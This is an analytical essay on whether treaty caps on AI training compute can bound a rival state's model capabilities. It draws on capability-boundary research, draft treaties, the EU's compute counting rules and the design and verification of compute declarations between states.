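A proof that no method could get more capability from the same compute would have to cover every possible model design and every possible set of training data. Scaling laws don't provide such a proof. The constant E in the Chinchilla formula is a floor on loss, but it applies to one kind of model trained on one kind of text, and it is the same for every amount of compute. A state could also get around any such limit by stealing a finished model, since it would have no training compute to declare.

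Experiments and published results can show whether a known method does better, and one success disproves the claim that no method does. Chinchilla beat Gopher on MMLU with only slightly more compute, and a Qwen1.5 model later beat both with a third less compute than Gopher. State A knows only the published methods and its own, so State B may have a better one.

The claim that few tested models have done better is about frequency, and researchers can check it by collecting scores. It is the weakest of the three claims and the only one with much supporting evidence.

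### A boundary fitted to thousands of models

Hanlin Zhang, Jikai Jin and two colleagues at Harvard and Stanford collected such evidence in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used about 5,000 existing test results from public leaderboards and tested about 2,400 more models themselves. Most were open models fine-tuned from a well-known base model, such as Llama 3 8B. For each model, the researchers recorded scores on up to six tests and the compute used to pre-train its base model.

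They then fitted a capability boundary for each test, which is the score that 98 percent of models with a given amount of compute stay below:

q = y₀ + h · σ(a + β · log₁₀ C)

Here q is the boundary score, C is pre-training compute and σ is the usual S-shaped function. The constant y₀ is the score at the bottom of the curve, h is the curve's height, and a and β set its position and steepness. The fit counts a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as a model the same distance below it. This pushes the curve up from the middle of the scores, where an ordinary fit would run, until only about 2 percent of the models lie above it.

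The boundaries at 10²⁴ FLOP, with all periods pooled, are:

| Test | What it covers | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Hard reasoning tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in MATH | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps about short stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

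The researchers chose the 98 percent level over the highest observed score because the highest score rises with the number of models people try, and one odd model can set it. For example, one fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 83 percent on BBH, while the next-best version scored 36 percent. The researchers did not look into the cause, but they note that isolated spikes can come from training for the test or from leaked questions.

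A developer planning a budget can reasonably ignore such outliers. State A has less reason to, because State B may try many versions of a model and keep the best. If each version independently had a 2 percent chance of exceeding the boundary, 35 versions would give State B an even chance of getting at least one that did.

### How well the boundary held for later models

To test whether the boundary holds over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the boundary to each of the first three periods and checked it against the next one. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of later models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent IFEval, more of the later models were above the boundary than intended.

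An error of 2 points is large here, because it allows 4 percent of models to exceed the boundary, twice as many as intended. Compute also accounted for only part of the accuracy. Across all six tests, the S-shaped curve had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

The back-tests also had a forecast horizon of only about three months. Even if efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would improve only about 1.6-fold in that time, which would hardly move a curve that covers several orders of magnitude of compute.

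The 2,400 additional models, which date from April 2024 to March 2026, allow a longer check. The boundaries fitted to the leaderboard stayed above the best scores of these models too, again with exceptions mainly on MATH Level 5. But of the 1,346 models that the researchers sorted by base model, more than three-quarters started from one released in 2024 or earlier.

In a separate analysis, the researchers estimated how the boundary depends on a model's number of parameters and its release date. For models with 13 billion parameters, the boundary on MATH Level 5, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end, and on MMLU-Pro from 15 percent to 52 percent.

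Part of that rise probably came from extra compute, since developers have trained small models on increasing amounts of text. When the researchers compared models by compute instead of size, the maths boundary rose mainly among the models with the most compute. Still, the pooled boundary of 54 percent at 10²⁴ FLOP looks out of date. A 13-billion-parameter model reaches that compute after training on 12.8 trillion tokens, fewer than Meta used for Llama 3.

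Leaked questions could have raised some maths scores. The researchers looked for this in 90 results on the 2025 AIME competition and found no clear sign, but could not rule out a small effect.

Declared compute therefore seems to set a more reliable upper limit on knowledge than on reasoning, perhaps because a small model has less room to store facts. This is only limited reassurance for State A, because State B can supply missing facts when it uses the model, for example by giving it the manuals for a power grid's control systems.

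### Why State B's model could be above the boundary

The six tests don't cover cyberattacks, so State A would have to assume that the boundary for breaking into a network behaves like the boundary for one of them. It would have no good way to choose between MMLU-Pro, where the boundary hardly moved in the back-tests, and MATH Level 5, where it kept rising.

The boundary also covers only pre-training compute. It excludes compute used for reinforcement learning and any that went into a larger model whose outputs served as training data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 49 percent on GPQA Diamond. The base model would have taken about 8 × 10²³ FLOP if Alibaba trained it on as much text as Qwen2.5-72B. The score isn't strictly comparable with the 42 percent boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP, because GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA and the testing conditions differed.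 But it shows how easily a finished model could exceed a limit based on pre-training compute.

State B's largest models would also be outside the range studied. To avoid extrapolating, the researchers back-tested only at levels of compute that appeared in both periods. The largest base models that appear at least ten times in those tests have 70 to 72 billion parameters and took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The back-tests don't show that the same curve would hold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

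There is much less data for closed frontier models. The upper boundary of scores on GPQA Diamond rose with compute among the models whose compute was known. On MATH Level 5 and a set of practice AIME questions, the researchers found no pattern of higher scores with more compute.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new training recipe or design could raise the boundary, and say this would show up when too many models in the next period exceeded the old curve. State A could keep its curve up to date with relatively little testing, since the researchers recovered nearly the same boundaries with about a fifth of the testing. But it can only update the curve with tested models, which do not include State B's.

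### Proposals to cap training compute

Under an early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), states would agree not to develop AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, and a separate Danger Threshold would trigger regulation.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes stopping training above a chosen compute limit by building restrictions into chips, tracking the chips and controlling their sale. It gives 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example. It argues that tests of dangerous abilities can't be the main trigger for a pause because they miss dangers nobody has thought of.

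Under the proposal, an expert panel would meet regularly to revise the limit, because better methods would soon make any fixed limit outdated. The panel would have the power to act quickly, much as the European Commission can update the AI Act's threshold without full parliamentary approval. It could lower the limit whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than any model before it. The proposal also includes a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise.

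This would work for methods that show up in models the panel can test. If State B found a better method and kept the resulting model secret, the panel would have no reason to lower the limit.

The most detailed draft comes from MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with these rules:

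| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The coalition could change both thresholds after the agreement took effect. Changes should be faster because only a few states would have to agree to them. MIRI still promotes the plan, for example in its *Summary* (2026).

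Scher and colleagues set a low limit of 10²⁴ FLOP because, they say, nobody knows how much training would produce especially dangerous abilities. They don't claim that models below the limit are certain to be safe. They also expect models trained at the limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect.

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit about 15 months after R1's release. At sixfold a year, it would take about nine months, so such a model would already have been possible when MIRI published its draft in November 2025.

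For this reason the draft also restricts research on AI algorithms. The compute cap limits what developers can do with known methods, and the research restrictions are meant to stop them from finding better ones. Inspectors would enforce these restrictions partly through interviews and whistleblowers. State A would have to verify compliance with both the cap and the research restrictions, and a research project is much harder to detect than a large data centre.

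### Hooker's case against thresholds

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. She criticises the thresholds in American and European regulation, but most of her argument also applies to a treaty.

Hooker's main evidence is that small models have improved quickly. On a public leaderboard, the best daily score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 percent to about 77 percent in two years. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. She attributes such gains to better data and to techniques that add little or no training compute. She also expects a new architecture to eventually replace today's, which could make any existing threshold irrelevant.

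Comparing models by parameter count makes Hooker's case look stronger than it is, because training a small model on enough text can take as much compute as training a large one. How often small models beat large ones also depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues repeated a later version of Hooker's analysis on a newer leaderboard and found that it happened often on MATH Level 5 but much less often on MMLU-Pro.

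Hooker's objection that nobody has justified the chosen thresholds is harder to answer. The 2023 American executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models. One model has since used six times that much compute, and Hooker sees no sign that such models are clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. She adds that policymakers need precise predictions over long periods, and that forecasts from compute are least reliable for these.

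Defenders of thresholds mostly reply that a threshold doesn't have to mark an upper limit on capability. Heim and Koessler call it misguided to debate whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, because governments can use both. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been trained with the most compute. GPT-5 is probably an exception, but the claim still holds as a rough rule.

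These replies defend compute as a filter, but that is not enough to justify a cap, because State A also needs to believe that models below the cap are harmless. Scher and colleagues cite Hooker but treat whether compute thresholds are appropriate as outside the scope of their paper.

Hooker proposes replacing fixed thresholds with a moving one. Each year, regulators would examine the models that score in the top 5 to 10 percent on an index of several risk measures, which might include compute. This would keep the workload manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶.

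A threshold that selects a fixed share of models tends to rise as developers use more compute, while a compute cap meant to limit capability has to fall as methods improve. A government that used the same number for both would face pressure to both raise and lower it.

### How better methods weaken a cap

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of better methods and cheaper chips. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer with a fixed budget can train a better model than before.

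Better methods weaken a cap stated in FLOP, because everyone who trains up to the cap gets a more capable model each year. Cheaper chips let more developers reach the cap but don't weaken it.

Pilz and colleagues still favour oversight of the largest computing clusters because the developers who spend the most usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones. Smaller developers reach them later, which gives governments time to prepare defences. This is a better reason to monitor large runs than to assume small ones are safe. AlphaFold, for example, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundredth of the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone develop biological weapons.

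A strict cap would also remove some of that early warning. Without a cap, a dangerous ability will probably appear first in a very large model, and regulators can then lower their thresholds before smaller training runs produce the same ability. Under a cap, nobody may train a larger model, so the first model to show the ability could be one that complies.

### How long a hundredfold margin lasts

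Suppose State A believes that a dangerous ability currently takes 10²⁶ FLOP, and the two states agree on a cap of 10²⁴. The cap then has a safety margin of a factor of 100. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a margin of M lasts for:

T = ln M / ln g

T is in years. A yearly gain of 3 is close to the older estimate for pre-training, 6 comes from Ho and colleagues, and 16 and 60 are MIRI's median and weighted average for developers who are catching up. The last column assumes that State A based its 10²⁶ figure on a typical developer and that State B already gets six times as much from its compute as that developer does, like a model at about the 90th percentile of efficiency.

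| Yearly efficiency gain | Full margin of 100 lasts | With State B six times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |

Even the longest of these times is short for a treaty, and State A might spend some of it negotiating. Using more compute at run time could shorten it further. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that more run-time compute could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as one trained above it, although a GPT-4-level model might not make good use of 100,000 times as much run-time compute.

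The cap itself would affect how fast methods improve. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers another reason to find ways to use less compute. But a cap would also rule out the largest experiments and leave developers fewer new frontier models to copy, so the catch-up rates of 16 and 60 might not last. If a research ban held the yearly gain to a factor of 1.5, the margin would last about 11 years.

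To keep models at the capability level that 10²⁴ FLOP allows today, regulators could instead divide the cap by g every year. With a sixfold gain, the cap would fall to 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP after one year, 2.8 × 10²² after two and 4.6 × 10²¹ after three. By then it would be below the threshold at which MIRI's draft begins monitoring, so regulators would have to lower that too.

A lower cap is also harder to enforce. A cluster of 100 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed could finish a 10²² FLOP run in about three days, but satellites reliably detect only sites with about 10,000 chips or more.

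## What a compute declaration must contain

A single compute figure leaves out most of what State A needs for a forecast, such as when State B trained the model, how it divided the compute and how good its methods were. Several governments have already written rules on training compute for their own developers, and these are an obvious model for a declaration between states.

### What existing rules ask for

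The EU's rules are the most detailed. As Paul, Weiss explain in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, the AI Act targets models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks.

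The European Commission (2025) explains how to calculate the figure in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The developer generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private training data, even data that is later discarded. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The same reasoning should cover failed attempts in reinforcement learning, though the annex doesn't mention them.

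The developer can leave out compute used for evaluations, exploratory research and failed experiments. It can also leave out compute used to train a teacher model for distillation, or a reward model that grades attempts in reinforcement learning. These exclusions make the figure easier to calculate, but a teacher model can add a lot of capability.

Developers can calculate training compute from parameters and tokens or from chip time. Every operation counts equally, whatever its number format. The result should be accurate to within 30 percent, in the developer's best judgement.

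The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice, lists what developers should keep on file. The Commission's AI Office can ask for training compute to two significant figures, along with total parameters, training tokens, chip-days and energy use. National authorities can get compute only to the nearest order of magnitude, and companies that build products on the model don't get it. Confidentiality rules protect what the developer submits.

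The AI Office can work with rough figures because it has other powers. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), it sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026. It can seek fines for false answers and test a model itself if the answers are insufficient, whereas State A can do neither.

The EU's rules may also not be keeping up with AI development. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says the Commission had not yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models.

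The American executive order of 2023, which is no longer in force, used a higher threshold. According to Heim and Koessler, it required companies to tell the federal government about any current or planned work on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of safety tests. It also required reports on large computing clusters, which could have helped officials check the companies' claims.

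California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total. But the public report it requires for each new model does not have to include a compute figure, so a reader learns only that the model is above the threshold. From 2027, a state agency must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify which models they cover.

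New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop or deploy such a model, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rule-making powers as broad, so the department might later ask for more detail.

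All these rules use compute to select models for further attention. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard way to measure training compute, but thought the exact method mattered little while the compute used in the largest runs was growing fourfold a year. The exact method also matters little for a forecast, because other errors are much larger.

### A declaration with one number

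Suppose State B declares that it trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and says nothing else. Assume that State A's curve predicts a score of 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same as GPT-5's, for a typical model with that much compute, and that a tenfold difference in effective compute changes the score by 9 points.

The table lists six reasons why State B's effective compute might differ from that of a typical model. Each error is a standard deviation in log units, where 1 is a factor of ten and 0.3 is about a factor of two. All the figures are assumptions.

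| Source of error | Assumed error | Why it could be this large |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure counts | 0.25 | It may leave out post-training |
| Training date | 0.45 | Methods improve quickly |
| Split between parameters and tokens | 0.20 | Small models trained on a lot of text use compute inefficiently |
| Post-training | 0.40 | Reasoning training can replace a lot of pre-training |
| Teacher models and synthetic data | 0.30 | Distillation can save several times the compute |
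| Rest of the recipe | 0.35 | Data quality and design vary |

The error for the date assumes that State B could have trained the model at any time in the past two years. If methods improve sixfold a year, those at the end of that period are 36 times as efficient as those at the start, a difference of 1.56 log units. If every date is equally likely, the standard deviation is 1.56/√12, or 0.45.

The last four errors are rougher guesses, but their total of 0.64 is realistic. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread between the 10th and 90th percentiles of efficiency, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.63 if efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

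If the errors are independent, the combined error is the root of the sum of their squares:

e = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e₆²) = 0.82

An 80 percent range extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, which here is 1.05 log units, or a factor of 11. State B's effective compute could therefore be anywhere from 2.6 × 10²⁴ to 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its model's score could be from about 141 to 159, which is roughly the difference between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.5.

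### Adding more fields

State B now adds one field at a time to its declaration. In this example, each field matches State A's best guess so that only the width of the range changes. In practice, each field would also move the middle of the range.

| Field added | Assumed reduction in error | Combined error | Effective compute (80% range, FLOP) | Score (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute only | None | 0.82 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ to 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 150 ± 9.5 |
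| Date and counting method | Date from 0.45 to 0.15, counting from 0.25 to 0.11 | 0.67 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ to 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 150 ± 7.7 |
| Active parameters and tokens | Split from 0.20 to 0.05 | 0.64 | 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 150 ± 7.4 |
| Number format and hardware hours | Counting from 0.11 to 0.05 | 0.63 | 4.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 150 ± 7.3 |
| Reinforcement learning compute | Post-training from 0.40 to 0.25 | 0.55 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 150 ± 6.3 |
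| Synthetic data and teacher models | Teachers from 0.30 to 0.15 | 0.48 | 7.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 150 ± 5.6 |
| Results of smaller runs | Recipe from 0.35 to 0.15, post-training from 0.25 to 0.15, date from 0.15 to 0 | 0.27 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 ± 3.1 |

**Date and counting method.** State B must say when it trained the model, so that State A can compare the model with others from the same time. Some error remains, because the newest models whose compute is public may be a few months older. State B must also confirm that it followed the EU's counting rules. The 0.11 comes from treating the 30 percent error those rules allow as one standard deviation.

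A compute declaration must state the model's active parameters and training tokens. Suppose State B reports 100 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens. Pre-training then took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 80 percent of the total. State A can also adjust its capability prediction for the inefficiency of training on 400 tokens per parameter.

The declaration has to give the number of active parameters. The EU form asks for the total number, which would be misleading for a mixture-of-experts model unless the developer's description of the design also gave the active number. For DeepSeek-V3, using total parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times the result from active parameters.

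**Number format and hardware hours.** This field hardly narrows the range, because State A already knows the compute to within about 30 percent. It matters mainly because State A can compare it with chip records and power use.

The comparison works only if State B gives the chip-hours for each stage. Pre-training would take about 17 million chip-hours on H100 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed, but might take only half as many with 8-bit arithmetic. For reinforcement learning, 10 percent of the rated speed is more typical. At that speed, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 14 million chip-hours, almost as many as the pre-training, which used nearly five times the compute.

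Generating synthetic data at the same speed, with another 10²⁴ FLOP, would bring the total to about 33 million chip-hours. An inspector who saw only that total and assumed the chips always ran at 40 percent of their rated speed would estimate 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 60 percent too high. That error could lead State A to wrongly accuse State B of hiding compute.

**Reinforcement learning compute.** State B should report what it spent on writing attempts and what it spent on learning from them. If the model wrote 10 trillion tokens of attempts, at two operations per active parameter, and trained on half of them, at six, the cost would be:

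2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ + 6 × 10¹¹ × (5 × 10¹²) = 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A declaration that counted only the training would leave out 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would change State B's total by just 7 percent. How the compute is counted therefore matters less than whether State A learns that State B did a lot of reinforcement learning. State A still doesn't know how well that reinforcement learning worked, which is why the example leaves an error of 0.25.

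**Synthetic data and teacher models.** Suppose a teacher model with 500 billion active parameters wrote one trillion tokens of training data. Generating those tokens took 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings State B's total to the declared 3 × 10²⁵. If training the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP, the EU's rules would leave that compute out of the total.

Adding the teacher's compute to the total would more than quadruple the declared figure, so State B should list the teacher separately, with its training compute, the number of tokens it generated and the skills those tokens covered. If State B bought the answers from another company, it might not know that model's compute, but it could still name the model and count the tokens.

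State B would need to report the **results of smaller runs**, at least five or six of them, with the compute, loss and test scores for each. State A could then fit a curve to State B's own recipe and would no longer have to guess how efficient State B's methods are. Loss should be measured per byte of an agreed text. The largest run should have at least a hundredth of the final model's compute, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP, because forecasts of test scores in the Pythia experiments became unreliable over larger gaps in compute.

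The smaller models also need the same post-training as the large one. Otherwise, State A would be forecasting the capabilities of a pre-trained model that State B does not intend to use. Even then, some error remains in forecasts for teacher models, because distillation may have helped the small models more than the large one.

When a declaration includes all the fields, the range is a factor of 2.2 either way. The Qwen1.5 fits, which used five or six models, had a similar range at 10²⁶ FLOP. This suggests the assumptions are reasonable, though those intervals were probably too narrow.

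### Errors that move together

Adding errors as a root sum of squares assumes that they are uncorrelated, which is unlikely for errors about a developer's methods. A company with unusually good training data probably also has good reinforcement learning and knows how to get the most out of a teacher model. If State A underestimates the company's skill, it will err in the same direction on all three.

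For two errors with correlation ρ, the combined error is:

e = √(e₁² + e₂² + 2ρe₁e₂)

This is the usual rule when the correlation is zero, and the errors add up when it is one. If a declaration contains every field except the smaller runs, the remaining errors are 0.25 for post-training, 0.15 for teachers and 0.35 for the rest of the recipe. A correlation of 0.5 between each pair of these errors raises the combined error over all six sources from 0.48 to 0.64. The 80 percent range then widens from a factor of 4.2 either way to a factor of 6.7, about as wide as it was when State B had declared only the total, the date, the counting method, the parameters and the tokens.

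Any correlation between the four errors in State B's methods is less of a problem for the estimate from a single number. Together, the errors roughly match a total spread that Mertens and colleagues observed, which already includes any correlation. The problem gets worse as State A subtracts one error at a time and assumes that the others are unaffected.

State B's choices can also cause correlated errors, which statistical rules for random errors don't account for. If State B wants to look weak, it can understate its reinforcement learning, omit a teacher model and choose unimpressive small runs, all at once.

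### From the index to the power grid

A range of 3 points on a general index would be useful, but State A wants to know about one ability. Suppose a test of attacks on power grids correlates at 0.90 with the index, as Epoch AI's median test does, and models' scores on both have a standard deviation of 10 points. Even if State A knew the model's general score exactly, its estimate of the power-grid score would have a standard error of 10 × √(1 − 0.9²), or 4.4 points.

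Combined with the errors in general ability, this gives an 80 percent range of about plus or minus 10 points if State B declares only the single number, and about plus or minus 6 if it makes the full declaration. The extra fields therefore remove less than half of State A's uncertainty about the power grid attack, compared with two-thirds of its uncertainty about general ability. Narrowing the range further would require testing State B's smaller models on something that resembles the attack, perhaps with hints so that they don't all score zero.

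### What State A could check

State A can check compute and hardware hours best, because they leave traces outside the developer's records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a global registry of chips, a record of who has owned each one, and reviews of computing logs after the fact. State A can also compare the declaration with power use. At about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the 33 million chip-hours would use about 33,000 megawatt-hours. But power use shows only that the chips were busy, not whether they were training the declared model, training another model or serving customers.

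Inspectors can link chips to the model they trained by re-running parts of the training. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training, and that the developer keep its data, settings and saved copies of the model. Inspectors could then pick some chips, compare their fingerprints with the developer's records, and repeat short segments of the training to see whether they lead from one saved copy to the next. Rounding errors may cause small differences in the results, which the inspectors would have to allow for.

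The inspectors would not need to repeat much. Suppose they divide the pre-training into 10,000 equal segments, 5 percent of which State B has falsified. The chance of finding at least one false segment in a random sample of 60 is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95 percent

Those 60 segments would take 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or about four days on 1,000 H100 chips at 40 percent of their rated speed. The same check would confirm the active parameter count, token count and number format, because the inspectors need all three to repeat the training.

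Re-running can show that the declared training happened, but not that State B did no further training elsewhere. To rule that out, State A also has to account for State B's chips, and Baker and colleagues doubt that today's technical checks would stop a determined state.

Inspectors could also repeat one of the smaller runs in full, since even the largest of these would take only about nine days on 1,000 H100 chips. But they would need to compare its data and settings with those used in segments of the large run. Otherwise, State B could submit accurate results from small runs that used a worse recipe than the large run.

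Teacher models are the hardest part of a declaration to check. Inspectors could see that State B trained on a particular file of answers, but they might not be able to tell from the file which model wrote the answers or how many State B discarded. If the teacher ran on an outside company's computers, State B's own chips would have no record of it, and State A would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers or that company's records.

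State A should not use a field it can't check to narrow its range. If it ignored what State B said about teachers but accepted everything else, its final range would be a factor of 3.0 either way instead of 2.2.

### What State B would give away

The table compares how much each field helps State A with the burden it would place on State B. The second column gives the share of the original squared error that each field removes in the example. These shares depend on the assumptions and on the order of the fields. After all the fields are included, 11 percent of the original squared error remains.

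| Field | Squared error removed | Main outside check | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and counting method | 34% | Chip logs and power records | Very little |
| Active parameters and tokens | 6% | Re-running segments | Roughly what the model costs to run |
| Number format and hardware hours | 1% | Chip logs and power records | How well State B uses its chips |
| Reinforcement learning compute | 14% | Chip logs and re-running segments | How State B divides its budget |
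| Synthetic data and teachers | 10% | Mostly interviews and trust | Where some of the model's skills come from |
| Results of smaller runs | 24% | Repeating a small run | How efficient the recipe is, and the recipe itself if inspectors repeat a run |

Declaring the date and the counting method removes a third of the squared error while revealing almost nothing State A could copy. State B could reasonably also declare the compute used in each stage of training, since rivals already know that reinforcement learning is important.

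Rounding the total would spare State B little embarrassment and reduce State A's accuracy only slightly. If State B gave only the nearest order of magnitude, as the EU form allows for national authorities, the range for a single-number declaration would widen from a factor of 11 to a factor of 13. With the full declaration, it would widen from a factor of 2.2 to a factor of 3.2, so rounding matters more once the other fields are accurate.

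State B would find it much harder to agree to share the results of its smaller runs. A table of losses and scores would reveal only how efficient State B's training recipe is, but State A would have no reason to believe the table unless inspectors repeated a run, which would require the data and the code. State B has the most to lose from sharing these if its methods are better than everyone else's, which is also when State A most needs the results for its forecast.

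A neutral inspector could reduce this uncertainty. State B would bring its recipe to a sealed computing site, where the inspector would train small models with that recipe and with a public one. The inspector would tell State A only how much less compute State B's recipe needed than the public one to reach the same loss. If this cut the error for the rest of the recipe from 0.35 to 0.20, the range for a declaration without the smaller runs would narrow from a factor of 4.2 either way to a factor of 3.2.

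State A would learn that State B's recipe was, for example, five times as efficient, without learning how. Even that could be valuable to State A's developers, because they would know such a method exists and is worth looking for. The comparison could also miss a method that works only at large scale, and State A could infer little about State B's post-training from a loss ratio.

Both states would have to trust the site, its staff and its software. If they agreed on one, they could consider using it to test the finished model as well. State B might still allow only the small models there, because they would be worth much less to a thief and would reveal less about what its best model can do.
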